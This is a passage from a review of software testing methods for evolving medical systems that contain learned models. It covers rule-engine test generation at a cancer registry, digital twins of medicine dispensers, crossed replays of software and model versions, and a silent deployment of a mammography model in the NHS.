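Black-box EvoMaster triggered as many different rule results as EvoGURI, but its tests found none of the planted faults, probably because it kept only ten tests. Once a request to an address has returned code 200, none of the tool's targets lead it to save another successful request to that address, even if the rule results differ. Laaber and colleagues recommend EvoGURI because it matched the best scores and is simpler to set up than the white-box tools. They used EvoMaster 2.0.0, whereas *Validating HTTP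 Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (2026) cites version 6.1.1, so the ranking might be different today.

The scores of 0.96 and 1 probably overstate how many real faults the tests would find. Laaber and colleagues call the planted faults relatively easy to detect. Nearly all the scores are also close to 0 or 1, which is odd because moving a date in a rule by one day should change the result only for messages with a date right at the boundary, and random messages rarely have one.

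Each score also comes from a single run on a single version. The paper attributes this to computing time, which it estimates at 791 days for the full experiment and 63 days for the part that the researchers ran. But running ten sets of tests on 2,279 faults at 10 seconds per run takes about 63 hours, not 63 days. Repeating the test on all ten versions would have taken less than a month on one machine and would have shown whether the tests remain good at finding faults as the rules change.

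Even perfect scores would not mean the rules are medically correct, because the tests use GURI's existing behaviour, including any mistakes, as the expected result. When a medical expert deliberately changes a rule, some tests should fail, and a person has to decide which failures are intended.

### The value of a stricter interface description

The registry's software automatically generates a default description of GURI's interface. This description leaves many fields almost unrestricted, so most random messages based on it contain impossible codes. The researchers wrote a stricter description by hand, using the registry's list of valid values for each variable.

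With EvoGURI, the average number of validation rules that returned Pass rose from 4.4 to 31.4, and the average that returned Fail rose from 5.1 to 37.9. The mutation score for these rules rose from 0 to 0.96. With the default description, no tool detected any faults in the validation rules, so the choice of search algorithm made no difference for them until someone had described what a valid message looks like.

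Valid messages can still be unrealistic. In the live system, validation rules return Pass 26.19% of the time and Fail only 0.05%. In tests with EvoGURI, they returned Pass 2.59% of the time and Fail 5.27%, about a hundred times the live failure rate. The extra failures are useful for testing how GURI handles bad data, but they can't be used to estimate how often rules fail in practice.

### Did the changing rules make testing harder?

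The number of rules nearly doubled over the ten versions, but the tools remained about as effective. They triggered more results as the number of rules grew, and the proportions of the different results stayed much the same. This suggests that software evolution does not always make testing harder.

GURI was a favourable case because its source code and message format hardly changed. The researchers also generated new tests for every version. The experiment therefore does not show how many old tests would still be usable after a rule change, or how long staff would need to sort out the failures.

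Older results are less reassuring. In *Automated Test Generation for Medical Rules Web Services*, Laaber, Yue and colleagues (2023) used the default description and found that the best tool applied between 12.86% and 25.81% of the validation rules. These percentages match 9 of the 70 rules in the latest version and 8 of the 31 in the second. If those are the actual counts, the tool applied about the same number of rules in both versions while the rule set more than doubled. The researchers nevertheless describe the results as consistent across versions. The stability in the later experiment may therefore depend on the stricter description, which somebody has to keep up to date.

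### Sending fewer requests

Automated tests send so many requests that they can slow a service down, which is a problem if the registry also wants to test its production environment. Isaku and colleagues tried to reduce the number of requests with EvoClass, a version of EvoMaster with a learned filter. They ran EvoMaster for ten hours on the first version of the rules and recorded 13,985 requests with their status codes. They then trained a random forest to predict whether a request would succeed. EvoClass sends only the requests predicted to succeed.

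Over ten versions and three environments, EvoClass filtered out about 31% of the requests it generated. On the first version in the development environment, it discarded 14,807 of 47,471 requests and sent the other 32,664, of which 4,137 failed. Without retraining, the filter worked as well on the last version as on the first, probably because the message fields had stayed much the same. The share of rule checks in which the rule applied did not differ significantly between EvoClass and ordinary EvoMaster. This share fell for both tools as the rules became more numerous and complex, which is further evidence that evolution can make testing harder.

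The filter's reported accuracy is too high. Isaku and colleagues state that it never discarded a request that would have succeeded, but EvoClass did not send the discarded requests, so their outcomes are unknown. The published accuracy figures can be reproduced only by counting every discarded request as a correct decision. On separate test data, where the outcomes were known, the filter recognised 94.2% of the successful requests. At that rate, about 1,750 of the 14,807 discarded requests would have succeeded.

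The filter also removes requests that could reveal faults in the service. In the training data, 35% of requests caused a server error. Some of these errors are faults in the service, such as a crash on a malformed date, and EvoClass learns to filter out the requests that trigger them. It therefore suits frequent tests of the rules, but the registry would still need occasional unfiltered runs to find crashes.

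### A learned stand-in for the rule engine

Another way to reduce the load on the real system is to run tests on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of its behaviour. Lu, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *EvoCLINICAL*, trained a neural network to predict GURI's output. The network has a separate module for each rule, and each module takes in a cancer message and predicts which of the four possible results the rule will produce.

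When the rules change, the stand-in must be updated. EvoCLINICAL starts from the old network and adds a module for each new rule. A search algorithm then selects a small, varied set of messages from a pool of 8,000 generated ones, favoring those on which the old network was wrong or uncertain. EvoCLINICAL sends these messages to the new version of GURI to get the right answers, then uses the answers to train the old modules further and the new modules from scratch.

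Lu and colleagues tested this on three updates, each of which added five rules. The table gives the F-scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Update | Existing rules, old stand-in | Existing rules, updated stand-in | New rules, updated stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 35 rules | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.54 to 0.79 |
| 40 to 45 rules | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| 51 to 56 rules | 0.912 | 0.923 | 0.63 to 0.94 |

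The main result, an F-score above 0.91, applies only to the existing rules, on which the old stand-in did almost as well without any update. Choosing the messages carefully instead of at random added only about 0.003. The stand-in was much less reliable on the new rules, which testers most need to check after a change.

Lu and colleagues suggest sending each message to both GURI and the stand-in and asking a developer to look at the disagreements. At this accuracy, there would be far too many to review. If the stand-in predicted each rule result correctly 92% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 56 results right for only about 1% of messages, so nearly every message would raise a false alarm.

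Testing against a stand-in also misses many of the ways the real system can fail. The network always returns one of the four results, so it cannot crash, time out or reject a date in the wrong format. It also learns GURI's mistakes, so if GURI has wrongly returned Pass for a certain kind of message, the network will probably predict Pass too.

The researchers use a stand-in mainly because many requests could disturb the real GURI. But the registry's developers had already made a standalone copy for the EvoGURI experiments, and a copy gives exact answers. A learned stand-in makes more sense for something a tester cannot copy, such as a physical device or another company's software.

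### Simulated medicine dispensers in Oslo

Oslo's health department gives patients devices to use at home, such as automatic medicine dispensers. A dispenser downloads the patient's medication plan, releases the doses on time and reports missed ones to a central application, which alerts a carer. To test the application properly, the city would need hundreds of dispensers of several types, but it sets aside only one device of each type. Sending too many requests to a device can damage it or cause the manufacturer's server to block further requests.

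Researchers working with the city have therefore built digital twins of the devices. Sartaj, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *HITA*, made two twins of a dispenser called Medido. For one, they described the device's states and rules by hand, which took one to two hours. For the other, they trained a small neural network on the device's replies to test requests. EvoMaster then sent the same requests to the real dispenser and both twins for two hours, at 100 requests a minute. The handmade twin's replies were about 94% similar to the real device's, and the learned twin's were about 95% similar. The similarity stayed the same when 100 twins ran at once.

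*Model-based Digital Twins of Medicine Dispensers for Healthcare IoT Applications* (Sartaj, Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports that a digital twin of another dispenser, Karie, was more than 92% similar to the real device. In *MeDeT*, Sartaj, Ali and Gjøby (2024) used a training method that lets a network adapt to a new device from a few examples. Their twins of three dispensers, a blood-pressure meter and a pulse oximeter were more than 96% similar to the real devices, and 1,000 twins could run at once. Adapting a twin to a new device or software version took about a minute, compared with 16 to 25 minutes to train one from scratch.

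These percentages are averages over many replies and do not show which replies were wrong. Suppose 1% of the requests in a test concern missed doses. A twin that gets all of those wrong and everything else right would still be 99% correct, but it would be useless for testing whether a carer gets an alert. Testers should therefore measure similarity separately for each function, starting with the ones that protect patients. Running 1,000 copies of the same twin shows whether the application can handle 1,000 devices, but it does not solve this problem because every copy makes the same mistake.

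The researchers had too little access to the dispenser's internal operation to compare it with the twin's. A twin also keeps behaving like the old version of a device until somebody updates it. Adapting the twin takes a minute, but the city first has to know that the manufacturer has changed something and collect new replies from a real device.

### Simulating the patient's home

Some of a dispenser's most important functions run only when something goes wrong. The patient may not press the button to confirm a dose, the battery may run out, or the network may fail while the dispenser is reporting a missed dose. A twin that runs in perfect conditions never produces these situations.

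Sartaj, Ali and Gjøby (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Environment Simulation of Medical Devices Digital Twins*, added a simulated environment to the digital twins of three dispensers. A tester describes the patient, network, battery and other components as sets of states and gives each uncertain event a probability. The simulator then triggers events at random and sends them to the twin. The researchers tried ten probability distributions with 30 runs each. The best distributions covered about 61% of the modelled states, events and other elements, while the uniform distribution covered about 35%. The diversity of the events reached 0.62 on a scale where 0 means all events are of the same kind.

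Sartaj and colleagues consider 61% acceptable because some events, such as a failure of the scanner that checks the medicine, should be rare in a realistic simulation. But testers often want rare events to occur. If a scanner failure could harm a patient, at least one test should force it, however rare it is. Random simulation is better at finding combinations that nobody thought of, such as a missed dose during a network failure.

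The probabilities are partly guesswork. Data on real failures were unavailable and the experts could not estimate the distributions, so the researchers relied on their own experience and the city's. If the application fails on 3% of simulated days, this reveals a weakness but not how often patients would be affected. The experiment measured how varied the simulated events were, but not how many faults they revealed in the application.

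### Replacing the people in the test

A patient using the dispenser is fairly simple to simulate, because much of the patient's part is pressing or not pressing a button. A medical coder, who must interpret free text and judge a suggested code, is much harder to simulate. Lu and colleagues hope that digital twins will eventually simulate coders too, but the one they built predicts only the results of the rules.

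The simplest substitute is to replay the coders' past decisions, but decisions made without a model cannot show how often a coder would accept a suggestion that is plausible but wrong.

A tester can write a simulated coder that catches a set share of the model errors that reach it, and vary that share between runs. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 reports and the rule engine rejects 20 of those errors. If coders catch half of the remaining 30, 15 wrong codes reach the database. If they catch 90%, 3 do. When the system is acceptable at one rate but not the other, the registry has to measure the real coders' rate before release.

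A fairly small experiment can measure how often coders catch the model's mistakes. Staff plant 100 wrong suggestions among ordinary ones and count how many the coders correct. If they correct 70, the true rate is probably between 60% and 78%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, since an absurd code is easier to spot than a plausible one. A language model could also take the coders' place in routine tests, but if it misreads a report in the same way as the coding model, it will approve the error.

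### Synthetic records

The registry's tests also use artificial records, because the law bars real ones. EvoMaster can generate messages in which each field is valid but the combination makes no sense.

A medication plan for the Oslo dispensers includes a number of days, a number of doses a day and a total that has to fit on the medicine roll. For example, three doses a day for 14 days make 42 doses. A generator that picks the three numbers independently rarely produces a consistent plan, so most of its tests check only whether the application rejects bad input.

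Laaber and colleagues suggest training a generative model on real patient records or using a language model to fill in the values. Either could produce more realistic messages. But the risk that someone could trace a record back to a real person is greatest for patients with rare cancers. Leaving out unusual cases would avoid this risk, but it would also remove some of the most useful tests.

A major advantage of synthetic records for testing a system with a learned component is that the tester can know the right answer in advance. The tester chooses the codes, then has a language model write a pathology report that matches them. A person still has to check a sample of the reports, because the text may not match the codes.

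Synthetic reports are likely to be too easy. One real Norwegian report described the edges of a melanoma in nautical terms, which a language model would be unlikely to do. If a coding model gets 99% of synthetic reports right but only 90% of real ones, a test on synthetic reports alone would show an error rate of 1% instead of 10%. Synthetic reports are therefore better for checking that data pass correctly from one part of the system to the next than for estimating the model's accuracy. The registry should evaluate its models separately on real reports where the law allows it.

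### A test with the model inside

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, describes what a test of a system with a learned component should cover. It distinguishes three places where problems can arise. The first is between the components of a single AI system, such as the data pipeline and the model. The second is between the system and its surroundings, for example when doctors use its recommendations to decide which patients to treat first. The third is between two AI systems, for example when a language model summarises patient records and a risk model uses the summaries.

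Zhou proposes tests at several levels for language models in regulated software. A new model version or configuration change would trigger a batch of tests, and the results would determine whether the version could move towards release. The next step would be to test complete scenarios and, where appropriate, run a limited pilot or a silent deployment that compares the new workflow with the old one.

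At a cancer registry, such a test could combine these proposals with the methods from the GURI experiments. Testers would submit reports where the hospital's messages arrive, not directly to the model. They would record the text that reaches the model, the model's suggested code and uncertainty score, the coder's decision, the rule results and the final cancer case. EvoGURI saves a test for each new result, and testers could do the same for the model, so that the saved tests include accepted and deferred suggestions for every type of cancer.

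Mutation testing also carries over. Instead of changing only the rules, the tester plants faults where the parts of the system meet:

| Planted fault | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|
| The interface cuts off the last line of each report | The system detects the incomplete text or sends the report to a coder |
| The model's code 00 arrives at the rule engine as the number 0 | The rule engine rejects the message |
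| The model suggests basis 46 instead of 60 | A coder corrects it, or a comparison with the patient's other reports raises a warning |
| The uncertainty calculation fails | The report goes to a coder |
| The coder's screen shows the suggestion for the previous report | The system notices that the report numbers differ |

To find out what the system-level test adds, the tester runs the model alone on the same reports. With invented numbers for 1,000 reports, the comparison might look like this:

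| | Right code in the database | Wrong code in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Model right in its own test | 942 | 8 |
| Model wrong in its own test | 35 | 15 |

The model makes 50 errors when tested alone, but the rule engine and the coders correct 35 of them. The database ends up with 23 wrong codes, 8 of which come from reports that the model classified correctly in that test. These 8 are the kind of failure that the Norwegian testers warned about in 2023. With 1,000 reports, their true rate could be between about 0.4% and 1.6%, so a registry would need several thousand reports for a more precise estimate. It would also need to trace each of the 8 to its cause, since a single faulty interface could account for all of them.

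## Separating the effect of a change from uncertainty

Suppose a registry updates its coding system and 60 of 1,000 test reports get a different code. The update may have caused all 60 changes, or the model may vary so much from run to run that about 40 codes would have changed anyway. Testers have methods for uncertain predictions and for changing software, but each kind tends to assume that the other difficulty is absent. In 2023, Laaber and colleagues wrote that the methods they knew for testing software under uncertainty did not deal with constant change, and that the methods for changing software mostly just compared versions.

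### How each difficulty undermines tests for the other

A comparison of versions usually assumes that the same input gives the same output, so that any difference points to a fault. Language models break this assumption, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the resulting problem to flaky tests. Suppose a model codes a report correctly in nine runs out of ten, both before and after an update. If a tester runs each version once, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the report will look like a negative flip, even though the update did not change the model's accuracy on it.

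*AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant decline in quality. This prevents many false alarms, but it can miss a real decline. If the old version codes 180 of 200 reports correctly and the new one codes 170 of another 200 correctly, the difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13). If the 5-point decline is real, a registry that codes 300,000 pathology reports a year would get 15,000 more of them wrong. The tester has to decide in advance how large a decline is tolerable, then run enough cases to detect a decline of that size.

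A different weakness of uncertainty tests is that their results apply only to the system that was tested. A conformal guarantee, for example, can fail once an interface starts to cut off part of the text. An update can also let more errors through without changing any of the model's answers. Suppose a system sends a report to a coder when the report's uncertainty score is above a threshold, and 100 of 1,000 reports meet this condition. A new software library lowers all the scores, so only 40 reports now exceed the threshold. If 15 of the other 60 have wrong codes, those errors now enter the database without review by a coder. A tester who compared only the model's codes before and after the update would find no difference.

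### The crossed replay

A *crossed replay* runs the same cases through the old and new surrounding software, each with the old and the new model. It works like this:

1. Store the raw inputs as they arrived, with their times of arrival.
2. Set up the four combinations and keep everything else the same, including thresholds, code lists and the test program.
3. Run all the cases twice through the old software with the old model. Any differences between these two runs show how much the output varies without a change.
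4. Run the cases through the other three combinations. If the outputs varied in step 3, repeat the runs for all four.
5. Compare the final decisions case by case, including which cases went to a person.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which concerns AI systems that analyse research data, treats a version as the whole fixed configuration that turns data into a decision, so upgrading a tool, editing an instruction or changing a threshold creates a new version. If a threshold changes together with the model, the replay measures only their joint effect.

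The test program is also part of the configuration. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested whether a model could recognise which of two videos was physically impossible. They ran each of 506 tests with four settings, which determined how much of the video the model used for its predictions, and labelled each test by its number of correct answers. They then changed only the software that turned the model's output into a score.

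| Change to the scoring software | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Test labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of a fault that averaged in meaningless zeros | 48.3% | 48.5% | 11 of 506 |
| Deliberate change in how much of the video counts | 48.5% | 51.1% | 214 of 506 |

After the deliberate change, 114 tests did worse and 100 did better. The number of tests with a correct majority fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose because more tests ended in a two-to-two tie, and the accuracy figure leaves ties out. The model was no better than guessing on this task, so a small change could probably flip many of its answers, and a better model might have changed fewer of them. But a hospital that updates its test program and its model on the same day could easily attribute such changes to the model.

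When outputs vary for the same case, the tester should use the average over repeated runs rather than the majority answer, because a live system usually runs once per case. If a program flags a woman's mammogram in two runs out of five, the majority answer is that she needs no further tests, but in live use she would have about a 40% chance of being called back. Repeated runs show how stable the output is for a single case, but new cases are more informative about an overall rate. For example, running 1,000 mammograms once each gives a more precise recall rate than running 200 mammograms five times each.

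### An invented example from breast screening

Suppose a clinic plans to install new image-processing software and a retrained model at the same time. It runs 10,000 stored examinations through all four combinations and gets these invented recall rates:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old image software | 5% | 5.5% |
| New image software | 15% | 7% |

The separate effects are differences from the 5% that the clinic has now:

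new software alone: 15 − 5 = +10 points

new model alone: 5.5 − 5 = +0.5 points

If the effects simply added up, the recall rate with both changes would be 15.5%. It is 7%, so the *interaction*, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain, is

7 − 15 − 5.5 + 5 = −8.5 points

An interaction like this could arise if the new software sharpened the images and the old model scored sharper images higher, while the supplier had trained the new model on both kinds of image. The jump to 15% is realistic, since *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar one in Scotland.

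A clinic that tested only its current system and the complete release would see the recall rate rise from 5% to 7%. If its limit were 9%, it would approve the release, and the recall rate would remain within the limit as long as both parts stayed in place.

The release becomes dangerous if the clinic later has to undo part of it. Suppose the new model fails on women with implants, and the staff restore the old model, which they consider safe because it worked well for years with the old image software. With the new software, its recall rate is 15%, three times the original rate, so in a year with 10,000 examinations the clinic would call back 1,500 women instead of 500. Restoring the old image software and keeping the new model would give a harmless 5.5%, but some equipment upgrades cannot be reversed, so the model may be the only part the staff can roll back.

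The order of installation matters for the same reason. If the clinic installs the software a month before the model, the rate is 15% for that month. If it installs the model first, the rate goes from 5% to 5.5% and then to 7%. A clinic that knows all four figures can install the model first and prepare a separate threshold for the old model on the new software, in case it has to return to the old model.

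The four rates do not show negative flips, so the clinic still has to check whether any woman with cancer has lost her flag.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the random error of four rates instead of two. If each rate came from a separate group of 10,000 women, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points for the interaction, compared with 0.7 for the difference between 5% and 7%. Using the same women in all four combinations usually reduces both margins.

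### Measured effects of combined changes

*MedForge-RSI* (2026) reports a case in which individually safe changes became harmful together. It describes a detector of forged medical images that keeps its model fixed while the system revises the notes, tools and instructions around it. Before any changes, the detector recognised 99% of forged images and 60% of real ones in the main test. In one configuration, the system accepted seven changes at once, each of which had passed its own test. The detector then recognised only 72% of forged images but 94% of real ones. Overall accuracy rose from 79.5% to 83.0%, which made the combined changes look like an improvement. Ten further rounds of changes did not repair the detector.

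Part of this may come from the changes' separate effects adding up, rather than from interaction between them. The tests of single changes counted only total correct answers, so a change that got three more forged images wrong and three more real ones right would have passed. Seven such changes could shift the balance between real and forged images a long way without affecting one another. The remedy in *MedForge-RSI* works in either case, because the system now tests the accepted changes as a batch and rejects the whole batch if results for real or forged images change sharply.

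The same experiments show how easily random variation can be mistaken for the effect of a change. The best configuration reached 87.0% in one run, but only 76.5% and 74.5% with fresh learning images. Its average of 79.3% was no better than the unmodified detector's. Tests of an update that involves learning should therefore repeat the update, because rerunning the finished version would not reveal this variation.

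This variation also affects another result in *MedForge-RSI*. A fault in the program that tested proposed changes let all of them pass for a while, and the same configuration then finished at 69.5%. *MedForge-RSI* attributes the full 17.5-point difference from 87.0% to the missing test, but the difference from the average of 79.3% is about 10 points.

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one model's output feeds another, including one that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of images. They found that improving a model can make the models that depend on it worse, even after those models are retrained. A hospital that feeds a language model's summaries into a risk model should therefore test new summaries with both the existing risk model and a retrained one.

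### More than two changes

With k changes there are 2ᵏ combinations, or 128 for seven changes. A smaller plan is to test the old system, each change alone, the complete release, and the complete release with each change removed in turn. For seven changes, this takes 16 combinations and covers every case in which staff have to withdraw a single change. It can miss a problem that appears only with a particular set of three or four changes.

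The FDA recommends similar comparisons in its nonbinding guidance on planned changes to AI devices. It asks manufacturers to compare the unmodified device with versions that each have a single change, discuss how one change affects another, and describe the combined effect of all the changes.

Sometimes a hospital wants a single figure for each change. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a fall in performance among several simultaneous shifts in the data using *Shapley values*, which average the effect of each cause over every order in which the causes could occur. The same calculation works for the screening example:

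software: [(15 − 5) + (7 − 5.5)] / 2 = +5.75 points

model: [(5.5 − 5) + (7 − 15)] / 2 = −3.75 points

The two figures are convenient for a report because they add up to the observed rise of 2 points, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a rollback. Someone who read that the model contributes −3.75 points might expect removing it to raise the recall rate from 7% to 10.75%, but the rate would rise to 15%.

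### When the old system cannot run again

A hospital can often rerun text and laboratory results through different versions of the software, but a clinic cannot repeat a woman's mammogram on the earlier version of a machine it has upgraded. Even where both versions are available, a second X-ray exposes her to more radiation for no medical benefit. Human review is also hard to repeat, because a coder who has already corrected a report may remember it. The registry therefore has to give the other versions of the test to different coders, preferably assigned at random.

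The clinic can usually still do part of the crossed replay by running both models on all the stored images from before the upgrade and all the images from after it. In the example, changing the model adds 0.5 points on the old images and removes 8 points on the new ones, and the difference between these effects, the interaction, is again −8.5 points. If the women screened after the upgrade were at somewhat higher risk, and this raised both models' recall rates equally, the interaction would stay the same, but the estimated effect of the new software alone would be wrong because it would come from comparing different groups of women. The Michigan infection study had only three of the four combinations of year and data route, so the researchers could divide the performance gap into parts but could not measure an interaction.

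To estimate the effect of the equipment, a clinic can use an *overlapping period* in which some machines have the new software and others still have the old version. Both groups of women attend in the same months, so seasonal changes and new guidelines affect them equally. But the machines may be in different towns, with different women and staff. Where one clinic has two machines, assigning women to them at random would solve this. Overlaps also tend to be short. If each group has 3,000 examinations and about eight cancers per 1,000, each has only about 24 cancers. A tripling of the recall rate would be noticeable with that many examinations, but a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would be hard to detect because it would mean only about two more missed cancers.

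*Reprocessed raw data* come closer to a true replay, because the clinic runs the same unprocessed X-ray data through both versions of the image software. But few clinics keep such data, and the old software must still be available. The method also misses changes that take effect before the data are recorded. For example, the Scottish upgrade reportedly included a higher radiation dose for small breasts, and reprocessing an old exposure cannot show the effect of that increase.

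If neither option is available, the clinic can compare *matched groups*, such as women of the same age and breast density before and after the upgrade. Blum and colleagues adjusted their Swiss comparison of machines for similar factors. Matching works only for recorded characteristics, and it can't separate the effect of the upgrade from that of anything else that happened on the same date, such as the arrival of a new group of women in the screening programme. As in Scotland, the recall rate of radiologists reading the same images provides a partial check.

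### Choosing tests on a limited budget

A crossed replay can produce thousands of changed decisions, and experts will have time to check only some of them. To choose which ones, a tester can combine what the change can affect, where the model's predictions are uncertain and how bad an error would be:

priority = share of cases the change can affect × chance of a wrong answer × severity

Suppose a registry updates the interface that delivers long pathology reports. With invented figures and severity on a scale from 1 to 10, the ranking might be:

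| Group of reports | Share affected | Chance of a wrong code | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reports, rare tumours | 0.90 | 0.20 | 8 | 1.44 |
| Short reports, ambiguous wording | 0.05 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Long reports, common tumours | 0.90 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.07 |
| Reports from another interface | 0 | 0.30 | 6 | 0 |

A tester who chose reports by uncertainty alone would start with the short, ambiguous ones, even though the update cannot affect most of them. Considering only the change would lead the tester to treat rare and common tumours alike.

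The figures in the priority column are per report, but a registry also needs to consider yearly totals. If it receives 1,500 long reports of rare tumours, 20,000 short ambiguous reports and 60,000 long reports of common tumours a year, the totals are about 2,160, 2,000 and 4,320 respectively, so the long reports of common tumours come first. For a hospital that treats patients one at a time, the ranking per case is often the better guide for severe errors.

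Each factor can be misleading. The share affected comes from comparing the model's inputs before and after the change, so a zero is only as reliable as that comparison. The uncertainty scores may also have changed, so the tester should calculate them with both versions and use the higher score. In the earlier new-library example, the old scores would still identify the 60 reports that coders no longer see. Severity is a judgement, and small changes to it can reorder the list. For example, raising the severity of errors in common tumours from 4 to 6 would move them above the short reports.

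A tester with time for 200 checks could assign 160 by priority and choose the other 40 at random from all reports. The random checks give the registry some chance of finding confident errors and unexpected effects. Huo and colleagues similarly suggest running a small set of tests after every change and the full set at scheduled releases, but they have not yet worked out which tests belong in the small set.

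### Recent proposals without experimental results

Three recent papers address uncertainty in whole systems, but none reports an experiment showing whether its method finds more faults or prevents more harm.

*Fuzzing Microservices in Face of Intrinsic Uncertainties* (Zhang, Yue and Arcuri, 2026) is the paper closest to test selection. *Microservices* are small programs that run separately and exchange messages, as in many hospital systems, and *fuzzing* means sending a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The proposed platform, UncerMaster, would monitor for uncertain behaviour such as slow replies, estimate its effect on the rest of the system, and direct new tests to the services where the risk seems greatest. It would also account for business importance and the cost of testing.

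The paper illustrates this with an online shop made up of five services. One service gives each payment a fraud score, then uses thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 to approve it, send it for review or reject it. The fuzzer would generate payments with scores close to these thresholds, where a tiny change in the score can change the decision. It would also delay or break connections so that, for example, the shop records an order but never creates the shipment. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a patient whose sepsis score is near the alarm threshold and whose next blood result arrives late.

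The platform is not fully implemented, and the shop is a simplified example. The paper also acknowledges that the method would have few observed failures to learn from at first. UncerMaster treats version changes as one more source of uncertainty, so a tester would still have to run the cases it generates on both versions to identify the failures an update caused.

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping a record of each uncertainty in a system that uses several cooperating language models to help interpret heart ultrasound. The record starts when the system detects the uncertainty. The system describes it and tries to reduce it. The uncertainty then counts as resolved, goes to a person, or expires, which means that someone makes a decision despite it and the record links it to that decision. Each entry also lists the earlier uncertainties it depends on and the later ones it affects. For example,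 a general triage program may classify a heart rate of 140 as an emergency while one for newborns classifies it as normal, and the record would show which later conclusions relied on each interpretation.

With such a record, a crossed replay would also show the tester when an update had changed how the system handled uncertainty, even if the diagnosis stayed the same. The proposal also covers systems that change while they run, for instance by switching between models for adults and children. The abstract refers to improved reliability in a real system developed with clinicians, but the paper gives no measurements and leaves the implementation to future work.

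*Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how uncertainties combine. Two sources of uncertainty may be independent, one may outweigh the other, they may amplify each other, or they may have conflicting effects. The paper argues that remedies also interact, so combining them can cause harm that none of them causes alone. For example, a developer might give a language model more background documents to reduce errors, then add a step that summarises long inputs. The summary may leave out the information that the documents were meant to supply.

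This position paper's three examples concern computer operations, not health care, but its claim about remedies is easy to test on a medical system. For example, a registry might want to give its coding model a patient's earlier reports and also shorten long inputs. It could run the model on the same 1,000 reports with neither remedy, with each one alone, and with both.

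## Checks after release and the rules on planned changes

A clinic cannot know from tests on stored cases how a release will perform on next month's patients, with the staff and machines it has by then, even if it tests every combination of old and new software. It can limit the harm from surprises by first running the new version without using its output in care, releasing it in stages, monitoring the results and making sure it can restore the old version. Regulators also decide which changes a manufacturer may make without seeking approval again.

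### From silent running to full use

A silent deployment, in which the output does not affect care, tests the model on live data, including the delays and gaps that a stored dataset may have lost, as in Michigan. But it can't show how people would respond to the model, such as whether radiologists would rely too much on an all-clear or how clinics would handle the extra referrals.

In a *staged release*, one ward or clinic uses the new version while the others keep the old one. Suppose a screening programme has ten clinics that each screen 400 women a week, and a new version raises the recall rate from 5% to 10%. If all ten clinics install it at once, they call back 200 extra women a week, compared with 20 if only one installs it first. The other nine also provide a comparison from the same weeks. During this stage, the programme can observe for the first time how staff use the output. But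 the first clinic may have unusual equipment, so the second should have different machines.

Monitoring continues after every site has the new version. It is the only one of these checks that can catch changes nobody planned or announced, such as a gradual shift in the mix of patients.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. If the recall rate then falls back to its old level, that is good evidence that the release caused the rise. A rehearsal before the release can show whether the old model still works with the new software around it. Rollback doesn't undo decisions the system has already made, though. A registry that receives 300,000 pathology reports a year and withdraws a faulty coding model after two weeks has to find about 11,500 reports and code them again, which is much easier if the database records which version suggested each code.

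### Google's mammography model in the NHS

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography model in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), first on stored examinations and then in a silent deployment.

The stored examinations came from five screening services, which contributed 25,000 women each, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. After exclusions, 115,973 women remained. The researchers followed them for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round three years later. Of the 2,001 cancers, the original screening found 876, 336 appeared between rounds, and the next round found 789.

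| Stored examinations | Model | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

Both sensitivities look low because more than half of the cancers were found only after the examination. For cancers that screening found at the time, the model's sensitivity was 91.3%. In a simulation, replacing the second of the two human readers with the model cut total reading time by 32% and raised the number of cancers found by at least 17.7%. However, it also sent 60% more readings to arbitration, where further readers settle disagreements.

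On these results, the model looked ready for use. Between November 2023 and February 2024, the researchers ran it silently at 12 sites belonging to two London services. It received 10,878 cases, of which 9,266 met the study criteria. The researchers had set each service's decision threshold using data from 2016. After about two weeks, they found that the recall rates were too high and raised the thresholds.

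| Recall rate | Service 1, model | Service 1, first reader | Service 2, model | Service 2, first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold (3,678 cases) | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold (5,588 cases) | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

With the original thresholds, the model would have recalled about 440 women, compared with about 175 for the first readers. No woman was affected, because the deployment was silent.

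As in Scotland, the model's scores had shifted relative to the threshold, but it still ranked the images well, so the shift did not show up in the AUC. When the researchers used the same short follow-up for both sets, the AUC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 in both the live and the stored cases.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several causes, including newer X-ray machines, a different mix of women and human readers whose specificity had risen. In the stored data, the model had already recalled 10.9% of women examined on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia. Only 4,692 of the stored examinations came from the newer machine, so they hardly affected the overall rate of 6.5%. Someone who had split the stored results by machine and checked which machines the London sites now used might have expected a rate near 11%.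 The study is therefore weaker evidence that live tests are necessary than it first appears, but it is strong evidence that an overall average is not enough.

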